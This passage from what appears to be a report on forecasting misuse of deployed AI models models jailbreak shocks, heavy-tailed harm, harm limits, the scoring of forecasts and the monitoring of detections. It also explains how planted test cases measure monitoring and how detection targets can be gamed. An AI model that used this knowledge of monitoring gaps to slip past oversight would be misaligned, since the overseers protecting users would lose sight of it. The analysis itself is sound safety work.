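e^(1.645 × 2.80) ≈ 100

in each direction, from $50,000 to $500 million. Four tenfold errors in the same direction would give a factor of 10,000, but independent errors partly cancel.

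The $5 million is the median. The mean of a log-normal quantity is

median × e^(σ²/2) = median × e^3.92 ≈ 50 × median,

or about $250 million. A developer that multiplies its best guesses and calls the result expected harm is thus too low by a factor of 50. Yet the mean is also a strange summary, because there is a 92% chance that the true figure lies below it. The highest 5% of possibilities supply 88% of the mean.

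Better knowledge can change the mean a lot. If the developer learned the success rate to within a factor of two, the interval would shrink only from a factor of 100 to a factor of 57, but the mean would fall from $250 million to about $100 million. The service would be no safer, and the best guess would still be $5 million. Similarly, the simulated experts' narrow ranges could lower expected damage even if their best guesses stayed the same.

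The mean also depends on possibilities that nobody can check. If the developer were sure that harm could not exceed $10 billion a month, the mean would drop to about $150 million, even though the original chance of reaching that amount was only 0.3%.

### The dispute over false precision

When SaferAI presented its risk models online, a critic doubted that multiplying many narrow estimates was worth the effort. The critic suspected that experts would be more accurate if they estimated the yearly damage directly from everything known about an AI model. In the critic's view, experts can infer little from a couple of benchmark scores about what a model such as Mythos Preview will do in the world.

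SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about, and cited older research in which breaking a question down improved the answers. A single overall estimate also does not show which factor drives the risk. SaferAI conceded that relying on two benchmarks was probably its main limitation, and that it did not know whether the gain from narrow questions remained after the estimates were multiplied together.

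The critic also argued that experts who agree on every narrow question but not on the total must disagree about the model that connects the two. Asking only the narrow questions would hide that disagreement, because the organisers chose the model. SaferAI answered that experts asked for a total may be imagining different attacks, so their disagreement may not be about the risk. It hopes to use both methods and check one against the other.

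Most of the disagreement was about how the factors affect each other, which the multiplication leaves out. More people will attempt an attack that turns out to be profitable, and companies that lose a lot of money will improve their defences. SaferAI agreed that its models were too static. It could model the links between factors, but experts would also have to estimate those links, and might estimate them badly.

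Such links can matter more than the factors themselves. If the logarithms of the four factors in the example had pairwise correlations of 0.3, the interval would widen from a factor of 100 to about 570, and the mean would rise from 50 times the median to about 1,700 times. Defenders' responses would have the opposite effect, because large losses would lead to fewer successes. A forecast that assumes independence without testing alternatives is therefore falsely precise, even if it reports an interval. The critic's direct estimates might allow for these links, but nobody could see how they did so. SaferAI had not compared its models with real incidents, so neither side could show that its method predicts damage better.

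### Which number to report

The uncertainty discussed so far concerns averages, but harm also varies from one incident to the next. Its distribution often has a heavy tail, so rare, very large losses make up much of the total. Murray and colleagues expect the damage per attack to be heavy-tailed. They suspect that experts handle such tails badly when asked only for an average and a range, and they suggest modelling the tails separately.

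Extrapolating from ordinary losses to extreme ones is unreliable. Suppose every incident on the invented service does at least $100 of harm, and the chance that an incident does more than x dollars of harm is (100/x)^α. If α is 1.1, the average harm per incident is $1,100, and the chance that at least one of a year's 12,000 incidents does more than $1 billion of harm is about 1 in 4,000. If α is 1.3, the average is $433 and the chance is about 1 in 100,000. A developer that had measured the losses in 100 incidents could not tell these two values of α apart. It would also have no good reason to think one curve describes both phishing losses and an attack on a power grid.

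The developer should therefore forecast frequent small harms and rare extreme ones separately. Suppose frequent incidents do $500 of harm each and average 1,000 a month, with the variation between months described earlier (φ = 9). Separately, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of a catastrophe that does $10 billion of harm:

| | Frequent harms | Rare catastrophe | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
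| Expected harm per month | $500,000 | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| 99th percentile for a month | About $970,000 | Zero | About $970,000 |
| Chance of more than $1 billion in a year | Practically zero | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The combined expected harm is higher than the 99th percentile, so almost every month would fall well below it. Changes in it would also be hard to interpret. A safeguard that halved the frequent harms would lower the total by $250,000, based on hundreds of incidents, while a single expert's decision to revise the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 would raise it by $1 million.

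Expected harm is the right figure for frequent losses that add up and that victims can recover from, such as most fraud. The developer can compare it with the cost of a safeguard. A high percentile is more useful for preparing for a bad month, such as when deciding how many investigators to have available or how much money to set aside for claims. But it doesn't measure how bad the months beyond it could be, and the 99th percentile in the table leaves out the catastrophe.

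For irreversible harms, such as mass deaths, the developer should report the probability that harm exceeds a stated level within a stated period. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer such a probability to an expected loss. It also avoids estimating how far the harm might exceed that level. The worst-case bound from the discussion of contamination models is little help here because it requires a cap on what one account can do.

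Forecasts of rare extremes have to draw on different evidence, such as expert judgement, near misses and detailed scenarios. For example, Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions about how a first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack using AI might occur. Forecasts of rare extremes and of frequent, smaller harms should still use the same assumptions about common shocks, because one universal jailbreak could cause thousands of small frauds and also give a capable group the many answers it needs for something far worse.

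## Using the forecast to decide, and scoring it after release

A developer can't act on a bare forecast of 1,000 successes a month, and nobody could check it afterwards. The developer must also define a success, specify the period and traffic the number covers, and give an interval. They must state which assumption most affects the result and what observation would prove the forecast wrong.

### A one-page forecast

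The example below covers the invented service's frequent, recoverable harms. Rare catastrophes need a separate page that gives a probability instead of an average. The example adds two invented figures: a limit of $5 million per month on expected harm, and a monitoring system that finds 20% of successes.

| Item | Entry for the invented service |
|---|---|
| Unit | One answer that gives an adversarial account prohibited help |
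| Period | The first 30 days after release |
| Traffic covered | All 100 million accounts and 10 billion requests, including the API |
| Ordinary month | 1,000 successes (95% interval: 450 to 1,750) |
| Common shock | 5% chance of a universal jailbreak, with 25,900 successes if it works for three days |
| Expected harm | 2,250 successes × $500 = $1.1 million |
| Harm limit | $5 million in expected harm per month |
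| Assumption that moves the count most | The developer blocks a universal jailbreak within three days. If it took 30, expected successes would be 13,450 |
| Expected detections | 200 in an ordinary month (95% interval: 90 to 350) |
| What would prove it wrong | More than 350 detections in a month without a universal jailbreak, if monitoring still finds about 20% of successes |
| Measurement | Detector version, reviewers' instructions and date, all fixed before release |

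The page includes a forecast of detections because the developer never sees all the successes. The developer also can't observe the harm per success, assumed to be $500, so even a perfect forecast of detections wouldn't test that figure. If each success did more than about $2,200 of harm, the same number of successes would exceed the limit.

### Comparing the forecast with the limit

Expected harm of $1.1 million is well below $5 million, but the developer should check how far its assumptions can move before the answer changes. If a universal jailbreak appears with probability q and works for d days, then

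expected successes = 1,000 + 8,300 × q × d.

At $500 per success, the limit allows 10,000 successes. With q at 5%, the service reaches that number if a jailbreak works for about 22 days. But a year without a universal jailbreak is compatible with a q as high as 22%. At 22%, a three-day response gives about 6,500 expected successes, or $3.2 million, and a seven-day response gives 13,800, or $6.9 million. A developer that can reliably respond in three days could therefore release the model even if q is 22%, but one that needs a week could not.

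Whoever sets the limit also has to specify whether it applies to expected monthly harm or to the harm in every month. Harm in a month with a three-day jailbreak would total about $13 million, which a limit on expected harm permits as long as such months are rare.

Estimating each factor honestly and applying one visible margin at the end is better than building caution into every factor. Doubling each of four factors multiplies the forecast by 16, and readers can't tell how much of the result is caution. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf".

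### Acting before the limit

Clymer and colleagues build their safety case, a structured argument that risk stays below a limit, around three policies:

- Before release, the developer tests the model and its safeguards, and releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit.
- After release, it keeps testing. Red-teamers may spend months on one line of attack, and they look for new jailbreaks wherever attackers would.
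- If a forecast shows risk rising past the limit, the developer corrects the problem within a month, before the limit is reached. It improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the model.

The forecast has to look at least as far ahead as the time a developer needs to notice a problem and fix it. One month is an arbitrary choice for that period, used for illustration. Suppose expected harm on the invented service is $4.5 million a month and growing by 20% a month. It is still below the $5 million limit, but in a month it will be $5.4 million, so a developer that needs a month to respond has to start now. If the developer waited until harm reached $5 million, it would rise to $6 million before the fix was ready.

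The developer also has to prepare for safeguards that fail suddenly. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak and found that a one-month response was fast enough because the harm took attackers months of work. They left faster harms as an open question. Phishing successes start on the day the jailbreak appears, so the one-page forecast includes the chance of a shock from the start. If the harm is both fast and irreversible, the developer can't rely on its response, and the safeguards have to be good enough at release.

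### What developers' frameworks and the EU code require

Companies' published safety frameworks mostly start from what a model can do, not from how many people will misuse it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve of them, lists capability thresholds as the first common element. Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough, and the leading companies describe that test in words:

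- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying very capable models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance.
- Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the remaining risk to be at "an acceptable level". Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, what other public models can do, and how often related incidents have happened. It acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.
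- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic also commits to publishing a report every three to six months that analyses the risk left after its safeguards.

OpenAI's rules may change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting its framework in August but still applied it in September, when it classified Astra as its first model with critical hacking abilities.

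The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a forecast. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a major advance on current practice. But the estimate may be qualitative, and the code gives "moderate" as an example, so a developer could comply without estimating how many people will misuse its model.

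None of these documents makes release depend on a numerical estimate of misuse. This is defensible when the numbers would be guesses, as with the chance of a catastrophe. It is much harder to defend for frequent misuse, because a developer can count detections and compare them with a numerical forecast, whereas almost any count is consistent with a rating of "moderate".

The code does require several of the one-page forecast's other items. Developers must include a safety margin and list the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. They must also act if they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, much as in Clymer and colleagues' third policy. When they set the margin, they must consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which they can know only if they have scored their earlier forecasts.

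### Scoring the forecast

Williams and colleagues, whose replay forecasts for ChatGPT appeared earlier, show how to set up a fair test. Before looking at the outcomes, they fixed the list of behaviours, the grading instructions, the dates and the scoring rule. They then graded live traffic with the same instructions and calculated

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)],

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of answers graded, and K is the number that show the behaviour. A lower score is better. On average, a forecaster gets the lowest score by giving the true rate, so there is nothing to gain from shading the forecast up or down. A forecast of exactly zero would get an infinite score as soon as one case appeared. To avoid this, Williams and colleagues add half a case to the count behind each forecast and one to the sample size, so that zero cases in a million answers becomes a forecast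 of one in two million.

A forecast's score is useful only when compared with another forecast's, and the simplest baseline is a forecast that nothing will change. Even a careful method can fail to beat this baseline, as the earlier results showed.

This formula scores a single rate and ignores the interval around it. To score the interval as well, the developer can take the probability that its forecast gave to the observed count and calculate −ln of it. Suppose one forecaster expects 200 detections with only Poisson variation, and another expects 200 with the wider range on the one-page forecast:

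| Detections observed | Score of the narrow forecast | Score of the wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 400 | 81.2 | 8.5 |

The wide forecast scores slightly worse when the count is as expected and far better when the count is double that. A year of monthly scores would show which range is more realistic, but would provide little evidence about whether the chance of a universal jailbreak is 5%.

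Registering a forecast in advance also lets readers see later changes. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They replaced these forecasts on 20 April, after improving the replay system but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts. The p-value for replay's advantage over OpenAI's difficult test prompts was 0.13 in the first version, 0.006 in the second and 0.047 in the last, so a reader who saw only the second version would have been too confident in that advantage.

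Two features of their test would not suit a misuse forecast. They measured days 7 to 21 after release, but attackers who have saved a jailbreak for a new model may use it in the first week. They also sampled about 700,000 answers at random, and could expect to notice a new kind of misconduct only if it occurred at least once in 35,000 answers. Successes on the invented service are far rarer than that, so the developer has to score the forecast against the successes its monitoring finds.

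### When detections double

Suppose the developer expects 200 detections and gets 400. The forecast gives less than a 1% chance of a count that high in an ordinary month, so something has probably changed. But monitoring may have found 20% of 2,000 successes or 40% of 1,000. No scoring rule can distinguish these cases using the count alone, because both produce 400 detections.

The developer can measure the detection rate directly by planting test cases. Red-teamers use accounts that look ordinary, the developer lets a known number of their attempts succeed, and the monitoring team isn't told which accounts are theirs. With 500 planted successes, monitoring should find about 100 if its detection rate is still 20%, and about 200 if the rate has doubled. With only 50, the expected numbers would be 10 and 20, and random variation could easily hide the difference. The developer also has to subtract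 any planted cases that monitoring found from the month's detections.

The developer can also run the detector it had at release alongside the current one. If the old version finds 200 of the real successes and the new one finds 400, the improvement in the detector explains the increase. If both find 400, either misuse has grown or attackers have switched to methods that are easier to detect.

Planted cases can mislead because they resemble attacks the developer already knows. A random audit gives a second estimate that doesn't depend on what monitoring happened to flag that month. The weighted audit described earlier found about 300 adversarial accounts, which at the service's average of 0.1 successes each would have about 30 successes between them. If misuse doubled, the audit should find about 60. Together, the two checks separate four cases:

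| Planted cases found | Successes in the audit | Likely reason for 400 detections |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | Misuse has doubled |
| 40% | 30 | Detection has doubled |
| 20% | 30 | Monitoring finds more real attacks but no more planted ones, perhaps because attackers now use a more obvious method |
| 40% | 60 | Misuse has doubled, and monitoring has improved only on planted cases |

The audit is less reliable if a few capable accounts, which it can easily miss, obtain most of the successes.

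### Why detected incidents make a bad target

Suppose managers want the number of detected incidents to fall from 200 a month to 150. The safety team could achieve this by letting the detection rate fall from 20% to 15% while the number of successful attacks stays at 1,000. A better team might cut successful attacks to 750 and double the detection rate to 40%, but it would then report 300 detections and appear to have failed.

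A rule that developers must report incidents can create the same incentive. Under the EU code, developers must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on its type, counted from when they learn that their model was involved, so a developer that looks less carefully will have less to report. The code partly counters this by requiring monitoring after release and stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company can counter it internally by setting the target on estimated successes, which are detections divided by the detection rate, and having a separate team plant the test cases.

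### When to make a new forecast

Some events change the forecast's inputs so much that the developer shouldn't wait for the next scheduled update:

| Event | What the developer should estimate again |
|---|---|
| A new universal jailbreak | The success rate, how many accounts are using the jailbreak, and how long it will work |
| A model with new tools | The kinds of misuse that are possible, the success rate and the harm per success |
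| A change in account rules, such as dropping identity checks | The adversarial share, and how many banned users return |
| A jump in linked accounts | The number of separate attackers, and how often they escape bans by splitting up their work |

The European Commission's code has similar triggers. Developers must update their risk report if a model gains tools that materially change what it can do, or after a serious incident or near miss, including one involving a similar model from another company. A developer that makes the change itself must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For their most capable models, developers must generally update the report at least every six months, which is much too slow to be the only check on a jailbreak that spreads in days.

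A developer can set numerical triggers for an investigation before release. The forecast for the invented service is about seven detections on an ordinary day. If every attacker had a universal jailbreak, there would be about 8,300 successes in a day, and monitoring that found only 1% of them would still produce 83 detections. A developer that investigates at 30 detections in a day would therefore catch the jailbreak on the first day it was widely used, provided that reviewers confirm cases the same day.
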